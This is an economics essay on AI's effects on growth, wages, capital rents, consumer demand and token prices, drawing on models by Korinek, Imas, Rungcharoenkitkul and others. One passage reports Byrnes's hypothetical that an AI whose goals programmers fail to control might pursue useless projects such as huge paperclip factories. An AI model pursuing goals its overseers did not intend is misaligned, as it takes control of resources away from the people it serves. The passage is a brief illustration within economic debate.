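Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff make up 62 percent, and AI can do some of their tasks or help with them. AI doesn't affect the tasks of the other 38 percent, such as builders, drivers and cooks. Firms assign each task to a person or to capital, whichever is cheaper, and AI counts as capital. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the work that AI cannot do limits output.

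Without AI, firms pay a yearly rent of 11.5 percent of the value of the capital they use. Of this, 5 percentage points cover wear and 6.5 go to the owner as a return. The elasticity of capital supply is 3, so a 1 percent rise in rent, such as from $11,500 to $11,615 on a $100,000 machine, brings 3 percent more capital than there would be without AI.

Each month, the model solves for the rent at which firms want exactly as much capital as investors supply. Only one rent meets this condition, because a higher rent reduces demand and increases supply. In Byrnes's argument, by contrast, producers learn as they build, so greater demand eventually makes AI cheaper. Korinek and colleagues leave out this learning and set in advance how much cheaper AI becomes. Their model shows that the market for capital can clear during very fast growth, but it can't be used to test whether Byrnes's feedback would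 keep the price from settling.

Wages for office and professional workers move only halfway to the market-clearing level each year, so the market for these workers does not clear. Firms lay off the workers they no longer want at the going wage.

### Hulten's theorem and the size of the gains

In the middle one of the paper's three scenarios, AI affects 30 percent of the work people do by 2030, and firms use it for 40 percent of that. It reduces the cost by 36 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Workers' share of income is 60 percent. Multiplying these numbers gives the rise in total factor productivity:

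0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent

This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. A small percentage cost saving in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by that percentage times the activity's share of spending. If haircuts are 1 percent of spending and become 10 percent cheaper to provide, total productivity rises by 0.1 percent. The result doesn't depend on how hairdressers use the time they save, because in an efficient economy an extra hour of their work is worth as much in one use as in another.

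The rule is less accurate for large savings because spending shares change. In the most extreme scenario, it gives a gain of 14.4 percent, compared with 13.4 percent in the full model. It fails for Jones and Tonetti's example of infinitely productive software, where it would predict an infinite gain instead of a gain below 1 percent.

The estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) and *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) both use this rule but differ tenfold. The next table is based on a comparison in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The cost savings in the last three columns are given as logarithms.

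| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of those for which firms use it | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Productivity gain | 0.7% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% by 2030 | 3.1% by 2030 | 13.4% by 2030 |

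Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent comes from a study that estimated how often automation with computer vision would pay at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel's strongest correction is to raise it to 50 percent, because computing has been getting about 22 percent cheaper each year, which would make many more uses worthwhile within a decade. Their figure of 60 percent for the share of tasks AI can affect is more doubtful, because it comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and an AI with the right abilities may still be unable to do the job. For the cost saving, they average three experiments, including one in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu left that one out because the task was too narrow.

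All these calculations give a one-time gain. Aghion and Bunel expect growth from automating production to return to its old rate once the whole economy has adopted AI. An economist who applies the rule to a fixed set of AI abilities therefore assumes that the economy will return to its earlier pattern of growth. Aghion and Bunel recognise this limit, and add that AI could raise growth permanently if it also helped to produce ideas.

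### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is. The scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
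| Capital, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by much more than productivity because firms also use more capital. In the substantial scenario, capital is 13.8 percent higher and receives 40 percent of income, so it adds about 5.5 percent to GDP. Adding the 3.1 percent from productivity gives 8.6 percent. GDP rises by 8.3 percent instead, mostly because unemployment is slightly higher.

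In the extreme scenario, AI does most of its work without people, and no new tasks appear for the workers it replaces. Workers as a whole earn almost the same as they would have without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Office and professional wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been, while other wages are 33.6 percent higher because physical workers have become scarce. Almost 18 percent of office and professional workers are unemployed. If their wages adjusted at once, the labour market would clear and only 2.6 percent would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42 percent lower.

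### Why workers gain when capital is easy to supply

The average wage rises in all three scenarios, even though AI takes over a lot of work. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) explains why this can happen. It compares economies in a steady state and assumes constant returns to scale, competitive markets and an unchanged interest rate. Under these conditions, better technology always raises the average wage, as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In practice they have mostly become cheaper.

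Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces $100 a year using $350 of capital. At a rent of 11.5 percent, owners receive about $40 and workers about $60. A new technology then lets the same people and machines produce $103. If owners tried to keep the extra $3 by charging more, investors would build machines until the rent was 11.5 percent again. The owners of the original machines would still receive about $40, so workers would receive about $63. The new machines would add at least as much to output as their owners charge, so they wouldn't reduce wages either. The argument holds even if the technology replaces workers.

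But suppose the technology creates so much demand for machines that the rent rises to 12.5 percent and stays there. The owners of the original $350 now receive $3.50 more. The technology produces only $3 more, so wages fall by 50 cents. Caselli and Manning mention this possibility but see no clear reason for new technology to raise the interest rate.

In Korinek and colleagues' model the rent does rise, and a simple formula gives the approximate effect on wages:

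0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in rent = productivity gain

The productivity gain in the substantial scenario is 3.1 percent. If investors supply capital less readily, its rent has to rise further, which leaves less for workers.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Rise in rent | Wage change from the formula | Wage change in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | −1.0% | −1.6% |
| 3 | 4.4% | +2.2% | +2.1% |
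| 6 | 2.5% | +3.5% | +3.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | +5.2% | +5.6% |

The differences are much larger in the extreme scenario:

| Elasticity of capital supply | Owner's yearly return | Capital, compared with no AI | GDP, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | +33.5% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3 | 8.3% | +56.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
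| 6 | 7.5% | +67.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | 6.5% | +82.2% | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

AI is equally good in every row, and firms have the same opportunities to use it, but the average wage ranges from 9 percent below to 30 percent above what it would have been without AI. The labour share falls in every row, even the one with the largest wage gain.

The test goes no lower than an elasticity of one, at which investors still supply a third more capital. If they supplied no extra capital, the paper's equations imply that the average wage would be about 30 percent lower and GDP only about 5 percent higher, assuming full employment. Capital would be so expensive and labour so cheap that firms would still use people for almost a third of the work that AI could do.

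Scarce capital also makes AI work more expensive by raising the rent, but not nearly enough to cancel the fall in cost that the extreme scenario assumes. If the rent stayed the same, an automated task in that scenario would cost 55 percent less than a person would have charged. With an elasticity of 3, the rent rises by 16 percent and the saving shrinks to 48 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the saving shrinks to 40 percent.

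Mediocre AI can be worse for wages than very good AI. When a firm automates a task, all the wages for that task go to capital, even if the firm saves very little. By an approximate formula in the paper, the average wage rises in the substantial scenario only if the elasticity of capital supply exceeds 1.3. If AI reduced costs by 18 percent instead of 36, the elasticity would have to exceed 3.9, which is higher than the value Korinek and colleagues use.

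### How elastic is the supply of capital?

The choice of 3 is based on *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), which also gives a reason for a lasting rise in returns, where Caselli and Manning could see none. In the standard growth model, people keep saving as long as the return on capital exceeds the rate at which they discount the future. In the long run, the return therefore comes back to the same level and the supply of capital is unlimited. *Uneven Growth* assumes instead that families lose their fortunes at random, for example when somebody dies without leaving anything to the next generation. The economy then accumulates more capital only if the return is high enough for people to build new fortunes faster.

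In their basic model, the gap between the return and the discount rate is proportional to capital's share of income after depreciation. If automation raised that share from 20 to 30 percent, the gap would permanently grow by half. They estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, although the return on government bonds has fallen. That rise fits their theory, but automation is only one possible cause.

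Their numbers correspond to an elasticity of about 6 after several decades of adjustment. Korinek and colleagues halve this to 3, and admit that even 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which takes only a year or two to build and attracts investors from around the world.

This is hard to believe for the extreme scenario. Capital is normally worth 3.5 times yearly output, so a 56 percent increase is worth about two years of output. To supply that much between mid-2026 and 2030, investors would have to spend more than half of normal GDP every year, on top of the quarter they already invest. Even at an elasticity of one, the additional capital would take about a third of GDP each year. If AI spread this fast, the average wage would be more likely to fall at first than to rise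 by 9.7 percent.

However, the model may overstate how much capital AI needs. When AI replaces $100 of wages in the extreme scenario, firms pay about $45 a year to rent the capital that does the work. At a rent of 11.5 percent, $45 rents roughly $390 of capital. But if a chip loses a third of its value each year, its owner has to charge about 40 percent of its price in annual rent, so $45 rents only $114 of chips. Investors might therefore need less than a third as much money to automate the same work, though they would have to replace the chips more often.

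Politics could also restrict supply. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions opposition to data centres among the obstacles that the scenarios ignore. In this model, scarce capital pushes the average wage down once firms have the technology to automate, so blocking data centres would benefit workers only if it kept firms from automating in the first place.

### What the model leaves out

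The model has one kind of capital with one rent and no separate market for computing, so it can't show what happens if chips are scarce while buildings and vehicles are plentiful. If chips made up 5 percent of all capital and their rent quadrupled while everything else stayed the same, the average rent would rise by only 15 percent, about as much as in the extreme scenario. A modest rise in the average rent could therefore accompany a very large rise in the price of computing, which matters most for whether the AI market reaches equilibrium.

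The model also leaves out people's decisions about how much to save. In standard growth models, people who expect to be much richer soon want to spend more now, so they lend only at a higher return. Under a common assumption, each extra percentage point of growth raises the required return by one point. A rise in growth from 2 to 15 percent would then raise the return from 6.5 to about 20 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in the extreme scenario. At that return, firms would want much less capital, and growth could not reach 15 percent unless foreigners whose own incomes were growing more slowly supplied much of the capital. Korinek and colleagues say this link between growth and the required return could raise the return substantially, and they plan to add it to the model. It would make a sudden boom less likely but would not stop AI from spreading over a longer period.

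The model also leaves out robots, which is largely why its scenarios end in 2030. Because people keep doing the physical work, growth must eventually slow. Even if AI did all office and professional work at no cost and investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, the equations imply that output would level off at about seven times its level without AI. Growth would then return to about 2 percent a year. The model returns to a balanced growth path only because it assumes that machines never learn to do the remaining jobs.

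Robots would also undermine Caselli and Manning's reassurance about wages. They argue that workers receive the gains from technology because labour is the only input investors cannot produce. With robots, the gains may instead go to the owners of another fixed input, such as a rare mineral. Caselli and Manning conclude that if robots were identical to people, wages and prices would both eventually fall to zero in an economy of total abundance, but their model can't describe how an economy would get there. Their result is a good reason not to expect automation in itself to lower the average wage, but it does not cover AGI with capable robots.

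Finally, the model assumes that when laid-off workers spend less, this does not cause further job losses. If it did, the market for capital could still clear, but at a lower rent and with less investment, because firms would have fewer customers for what the new machines could produce.

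## Who buys the output when machines do the work

Most growth models of AI assume somebody will buy whatever the economy can produce. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) points out that economists who study AI mostly ask how much it will raise productivity, and few ask what the extra output will be for. If customers ran out, additional AIs would have no profitable work. The AI market could then reach equilibrium after all, but with machines idle and many people out of work.

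### Workers are also customers

The writer Martin Ford argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that an economy built on mass production must decline once automation has gone far enough, because the people who depend on jobs for their income also buy the products. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms that see this coming might automate anyway. Each firm keeps everything it saves by replacing a worker, but shares the lost sales with its rivals.

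Suppose, using the ratios in the paper's example, that a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same work for $30. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their pay from new work or benefits. Replacing one worker then saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. If ten firms share the market, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales. Some tasks are harder to hand over to AI than others, so each firm keeps automating until handing over one more task would cost $66.50. The firms would earn the most if they all stopped when that cost reached $35, but they automate 1.9 times as many tasks.

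Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is $31.50 here. They argue that a universal basic income would raise living standards but leave the incentive to automate unchanged.

The market still clears in the basic version of the model. Firms produce as much as before, and the price falls until people buy all the output. Profits and wages fall, but the calculation leaves out what buyers gain from the lower price. It also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products.

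Say's law, the usual reply to Ford, is that production creates the income to buy what it produces. If a firm replaces a worker paid $100 with a machine that costs $30, the $30 goes to whoever makes and runs the machine. The other $70 goes to the firm's owners as profit, or stays with its customers if the price falls. No income has disappeared, so the serious version of Ford's worry is that the new recipients may not spend it. If an owner puts the $70 in a bank that can't find a borrower for it, somebody else's sales fall by $70.

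### When growth could turn negative

Alex Imas and Moll had listed buyers for the output among the conditions for double-digit growth. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), Imas works out what a collapse in demand would require. The essay begins with an example that Cunningham suggested, an island where 100 workers catch fish and harvest coconuts using nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. If machines take over only the fishing, the workers all harvest coconuts and fish become cheaper. If machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

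In Imas's simplest model, which has no investment, firms produce only what people want to buy:

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

At first, workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents, so the average is 62 cents. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. Then AI cuts workers' share of income to 5 percent, and the average drops to 23.5 cents. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

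The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when goods get cheaper. With Imas's other numbers unchanged, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Rise in baseline spending | Output shrinks if the labour share falls below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |
| 111% or more | Never |

Imas's example is close to the second row, where even a small fall in the labour share would shrink the economy. Imas cites lighting to show that people can have enough of something. Its real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not use 40,000 times as much. A reader of the essay put the increase in use at about 13,000-fold per person. If that is right, spending on light per person fell by about two thirds. That would make lighting a good example of a sector that shrinks relative to the economy, but a poor one of people losing interest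 in buying more.

For output to fall, savings must also fail to turn into investment. Normally, when people save more, interest rates fall until businesses borrow the money and spend it on buildings and machines. But rates cannot fall far below zero, because people would hold cash rather than lend it. In a version of the example with investment, firms at first invest 15 percent of output. After the labour share collapses, they would have to invest more than 50 percent to keep output at 100. Imas considers that unrealistic unless firms have many more profitable projects, and output drops to about 37 instead.

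If machines can build machines, however, such high investment may be realistic. Imas assumes that capital is worth three times yearly output. If 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, investing 15 percent of output only replaces what wears out, while investing 53 percent makes the capital stock grow by about 13 percent a year. If machines do all the work, output grows just as fast, and firms building more machines buy much of it. The same economy could therefore shrink or boom, depending partly on what investors expect. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) also deals with self-fulfilling automation, whereas in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model each firm automates regardless of what it expects the others to do.

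Imas concludes that AI probably won't make growth negative. For that to happen, machines would have to take over nearly all work while their owners found nothing new to buy and governments did nothing. But Imas expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

### How automation could stall

In October 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026). Rungcharoenkitkul uses a model to argue that automation on a very large scale would raise the share of output that goes into investment. The consumer market would shrink relative to the economy, and AI innovation might no longer earn enough to pay for itself. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes an earlier draft of the model and its results.

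Production consists of many tasks, and AI can take over a growing share of them. Firms pay to automate another task only if they expect the profits to cover the cost. At first, automation raises output. But it also moves income from workers to owners, who spend a smaller share of it and invest much of it in more AI, so consumption grows more slowly than output. Firms expect a smaller market for what AI produces and stop paying for further automation, even though the technology would allow it.

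A simplified version of the firm's decision shows what this requires:

value of an innovation = yearly profit / (interest rate + rate at which profit erodes)

Profit falls over time because rivals copy the product or replace it with a better one. Suppose a new product earns 0.2 percent of consumer spending in its first year, the interest rate is 4 percent and profit falls by 10 percent a year.

| Output | Consumption | Value of the innovation |
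|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 90 | 1.29 |

If the innovation costs 1 to develop, firms just break even in the first row and lose money in the second. Consumption is 30 percent of output in both the last two rows, but innovation is profitable in the last one because the consumer market has grown. It would not be profitable if the development cost had tripled along with output. Automation therefore stalls only if the cost of the next innovation grows faster than the consumer market, and AI that does research might keep that cost down. Innovators can also sell to other businesses. A better mining robot, for example, may earn most of its profit from companies that supply chip factories.

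Rungcharoenkitkul produces four scenarios by varying how many tasks AI can take over and how much innovation depends on consumers:

| Scenario | Growth of output | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Stays the same |
| Limited productivity boost | Higher by a constant margin | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps rising | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Rises, then falls below its old level |

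The natural rate of interest is the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps spending in line with what the economy can produce. The labour share falls towards zero with transformative AI. It falls less in the demand-bottleneck scenario, because automation stalls, but still more than in the other two.

The policy lessons are mainly for central banks. A bottleneck would push inflation down, while expectations of higher productivity could push it up if they made people spend more. But growth and the natural rate rise at first in both the bottleneck and the transformative scenario, so a central bank couldn't use either to tell early on which scenario it was facing. BIS adds that interest rates will depend on three uncertainties: how far AI profits rely on consumers, how quickly competition reduces those profits, and how fast AI products and equipment become obsolete.

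### Machines that buy machines

Companies that buy robots are customers, just as families that buy dinner are. Leaving out government and foreign trade, everything an economy produces goes to either consumption or investment. Suppose consumption falls steadily from 70 to 30 percent of output over ten years and then stays there. Suppose also that machines do all the work, capital is worth 3.5 times yearly output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year.

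| Year | Output | Consumption | Investment | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 133 | 66 | 66 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 230 | 69 | 161 | 15% |
| 15 | 462 | 139 | 323 | 15% |
| 20 | 929 | 279 | 650 | 15% |

Consumption dips by about 5 percent and has almost recovered by year 10. After that it grows by 15 percent a year, as does the rest of the economy. By year 20, people consume four times as much as at the start, although they buy a much smaller share of output. Consumption doesn't need to grow this fast for the economy to expand. In von Neumann's model, the economy expands while people consume only necessities.

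The expansion can continue as long as each new machine adds as much output as the last. But if land or energy ran short and capital rose to 14 times yearly output, investing 70 percent of output would only replace worn-out machines. Owners would have good reason to stop investing so much, because they would be giving up most of what the economy produced for no growth.

The expansion also depends on investors' confidence. An economy that spends mostly on investment can grow very fast, but its spending falls much more if investors stop expanding. In year 10, replacing worn-out machines takes only 40 of the 161 invested. If investors stopped expanding and consumption stayed at 69, total spending would be 109, less than half of what the economy could produce. The same decision in year 0 would have reduced spending only from 100 to about 88.

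AI companies already create a lot of demand for one another. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) found that 55 percent, by value, of the investment AI firms received through deals between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. In deals between AI firms, 46 percent of the money went to companies that also had a supply relationship with the investor. Orders for chips and data centres are real demand, whoever pays for them, but investors will keep paying only if they expect enough customers from outside these firms eventually.

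### Can an AI be a final consumer?

Byrnes answered jmh's question about Say's law by comparing AGIs to a growing human population. Another reader objected that people are capable of final consumption, meaning that they want some things for their own sake, not to make more money later. The reader asked how an AI could do that.

Byrnes replied that the economy doesn't depend on people wanting films and fast cars in particular. Jeff Bezos dreamed of rockets as a child and now puts about $2 billion a year into the space company Blue Origin. The economy would not collapse if everybody spent their spare money on ambitious projects like that. Programmers could also give an AI the goal of carrying out a project, such as curing cancer. If they failed to control its goals, the project might be something useless to people, such as building enormous paperclip factories.

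The reader thought it mattered whose money paid for the project. People can spend their own money on rockets without seeking a profit. But if every large listed company announced that it would spend all its funds that way, banks and bondholders would have to write down what they expected to get back, and the economy would collapse.

Byrnes considered the difference between final and intermediate goods a matter of accounting. A slave owner's spending on food for enslaved workers presumably counted as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. If the workers had been legally reclassified as indentured servants, the same food would have counted as consumption, and GDP would have risen even with no change in the amount of food eaten.

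Byrnes is right that the classification does not affect physical output, since a rocket takes the same amount of steel whoever wants it. But ownership does affect whether the spending can last, as the reader says. A company's AI can keep building rockets only while the company's owners and lenders expect a return or are willing to pay for the project themselves. An AI with legal rights to its earnings could spend them as it liked, so its demand would not depend on human customers. Byrnes's analogy with population growth therefore works best for AIs that own property.

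### Who owns the machines

Imas's example assumes that owners spend 20 cents of each extra dollar of income. According to *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), an extra dollar of AI profits already included in share values creates only about 1.6 cents of consumer demand, given who owns shares and how they spend. But this figure measures spending relative to wealth, not income. If the shares earned 5 percent a year, owners would be spending about a third of the extra income, more than Imas assumes.

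Other economists worry that people would save too little. In *Robots Are Us*, Seth Benzell and colleagues describe an economy in which young people save part of their wages and live on the savings when they are old. When software starts to last longer, programmers are in demand at first, but the growing stock of old code eventually replaces them. Wages fall, the young save less, and the economy can no longer maintain its physical capital. Imas reports a simulation in which national income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level as the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. When people save a much larger share of their wages, the same technology makes them permanently better off.

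Too little saving makes capital scarce, which raises its return and so interest rates, while too little spending lowers the natural rate of interest. Long-term interest rates would therefore be one of the better signs of which problem an automated economy had.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation no longer needs workers' savings. They count AI as "artificial labour", which works like a person but which investors can build and own. Automation reaches "breakaway" when

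saving from capital income + saving from artificial labour's income ≥ investment needed to continue automation

Suppose output is 100, automation needs investment of 20, and owners save 40 percent of their income. If owners receive 40, they save 16, and the other 4 has to come from workers. Once owners receive 50, they save 20 and can pay for all of the investment themselves. Further automation can increase owners' savings even if it reduces output. If output fell to 95 but owners received 57 of it, they would save 22.8.

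Workers' total income may still shrink after breakaway because fewer jobs remain, though Edhan and Hellman show that average pay in those jobs can hold steady or rise. Breakaway means that owners can afford to keep automating, but they may choose not to if they expect too few customers, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's bottleneck.

Imas's preferred remedy for weak demand is a national investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does for state residents. People could not sell their stakes, so nobody could lose them through a bad decision or a scam. The next table adds such a fund to Imas's no-investment example. Wages are 5 percent of income in every row, and workers spend the same share of their dividends as of their wages.

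| Share of capital income paid to workers | Output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 52 |
| 25% | 67 |
| 55% | 100 |

The fund would have to pay out more than half of all capital income to restore output, unless cheaper goods led people to buy much more.

The collapse in Imas's example and the bottleneck in Rungcharoenkitkul's model both depend on the machines' owners spending little of what they earn. Ownership matters less in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, where giving workers shares in their firms reduces excess automation but doesn't eliminate it. Limits from scarce land or energy would apply whoever owned the machines.

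Wider ownership could also raise or lower growth, depending on whether machines are idle. If they are, people spending their dividends would put the machines back to work and raise output. If every machine is already in use, higher consumption leaves less to invest. In the example where machines buy machines, raising consumption from 30 back to 70 percent of output would reduce growth from 15 percent a year to less than 4.

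## Prices and quantities in the AI market so far

Businesses already buy enough AI for economists to follow its price from week to week. Buyers usually pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models and can switch by changing one setting. These developers switch unusually quickly, and they don't include people who use ChatGPT directly or large companies with negotiated contracts, so OpenRouter's figures may exaggerate how strongly the average buyer reacts to price and quality.

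### Which prices fell and which rose

A given level of AI ability has become much cheaper. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked the cheapest model at each level of a benchmark index and found that the lowest price for ability like that of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated a slower fall of 71 percent a year between early 2024 and October 2026, or about 12-fold every two years. Their estimate holds ability, speed and other features fixed and gives more weight to the models that people used most. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives a figure in between, a fall of around 90 percent in 16 months for GPT-4's level of ability.

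The 1,000-fold figure is so large partly because it uses the lowest price available for a given test score. Most buyers do not choose the cheapest model with that score, so 71 percent a year is probably the better estimate for the models people use.

Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5 percent of weeks. Weighted by use, the prices of existing models rose by about 11 percent a year, because promotional launch prices ended for two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A given level of ability gets cheaper because companies release better models at similar prices. Anthropic, for example, charged almost the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

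Buyers have used the savings mainly to switch to more capable models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price per million input tokens stayed close to $1 through 2025, while the median ability of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on the benchmark index. Zhang and colleagues, who studied a longer period, found that the average price paid per token fell by 17 percent a year.

Chips became more expensive to rent in early 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year contract for an H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, because newer ones do more work per dollar. Newer chips became scarce too. The investor Tunguz reports that the hourly premium for a B200 over the older H200 fell to $0.28 in November 2025, when supply was plentiful, and later rose to $1.80.

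SemiAnalysis also found that suppliers had run out of chips to rent without a long contract, even after raising prices. The prices of memory, fibre-optic cable, data-centre space and power-generating gas turbines had jumped too, because supply could not grow quickly enough.

Whether chip rents kept rising after March is less clear. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a median of about $3.39 an hour from one price aggregator, and *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's prepaid H100s at $5.97. But shorter rentals usually cost more than one-year contracts, so these figures do not show a further increase.

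AI work can become cheaper even while chip-hours become more expensive. If chip rents rise by 40 percent in a year, the price of a given level of ability falls by 71 percent, and sellers' profit margins stay the same, then each chip-hour must do 4.8 times as much work as before. In Restrepo's model, such a gain would lower the ceiling on the wages of people who compete with AI, even though chips cost more.

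AI use has grown very fast. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week by October 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that this growth was no faster than the growth in tokens Google reports across all its products. Useful work has grown less than token counts, however, because models that reason at length use many more tokens for each answer.

Spending has grown less dramatically. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, or about $280 billion in total. The two totals are not comparable because firms' planned AI investment can include much more than payments for generative AI.

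| | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed level of ability | Early 2024 to October 2026 | −71% a year |
| Average price paid per token | Early 2024 to October 2026 | −17% a year |
| Prices of existing models, weighted by use | Early 2024 to October 2026 | +11% a year |
| One-year H100 rental | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% in total |
| Weekly tokens on OpenRouter | February 2024 to October 2026 | 13,700-fold in total |
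| US firms' AI spending per employee | 2025 to 2026 (expected) | +52% |

### Why these figures do not reveal the demand curve

Token use on OpenRouter grew about 35-fold a year while the price of a fixed level of ability fell by 71 percent a year. Dividing the log change in tokens by the log change in price gives a price elasticity of 2.9. This estimate would be right only if falling prices were the sole reason people bought more, but the demand curve also shifted as models gained new abilities, developers built products around them, and more people heard of OpenRouter.

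The next table shows how much demand must have grown for other reasons under different assumptions about the elasticity.

| Assumed price elasticity | Growth in demand at an unchanged price |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19-fold a year |
| 1.1 | 9-fold a year |
| 2 | 3-fold a year |
| 2.9 | None |

All four rows fit the same prices and quantities. To choose between them, an economist needs a price change that wasn't caused by a change in how much buyers want AI. If a data centre operator got cheaper electricity and cut its prices, for instance, any extra sales would be a movement along the demand curve.

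### What studies of demand have found

Demirer and colleagues looked for such price changes among companies that run the same open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model itself, so any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Some of these hosts charge much more than others for the same model. The researchers compared hosts of one model on the same day, which ruled out differences in the model's quality and overall popularity. They also controlled for each host's usual popularity, speed and capacity for long texts.

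With controls for model and host, the price elasticity of demand estimated from 32,539 daily observations in 2025 was 1.11. At that elasticity, a host that cut its price by 10 percent would sell about 12 percent more tokens. Without the controls, the estimate was only 0.55, because better models cost more and also attract more customers.

The elasticity for the whole market must be lower than 1.11, because a cheaper host takes some customers from other hosts. Suppose ten hosts sell 100 tokens each, and one cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 112. If nine of the extra 12 tokens came from rivals, total sales rose by only three. If all ten hosts cut their prices, none would take customers from the others. Each would sell about three more tokens, so total sales would rise by about 3 percent, an elasticity of roughly 0.3. The split is invented, but it shows how much the two elasticities can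 differ. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheap hosts automatically, so part of the response may come from its software rather than from buyers.

Zhang and colleagues compared different models and estimated an elasticity of about 0.7. They hoped to use the arrival of two very cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 as an outside shock, but rivals barely changed their prices in response. The same calculation gave similar results for other eight-week periods, so the estimate reflected ordinary differences between cheap and expensive models. If expensive models have advantages that the benchmarks miss, the true elasticity is higher. The few price changes on existing models suggest an elasticity of 0.87, with a plausible range from 0.36 to 1.49.

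An elasticity below one is hard to reconcile with profit maximization, because a seller could earn more by raising its price and serving fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues instead inferred an elasticity between 1.4 and 1.9 from observed profit margins. But the Toulouse School of Economics notes that AI companies appear to put growth ahead of short-term profit. If they deliberately charge too little, an estimate based on margins will be too high.

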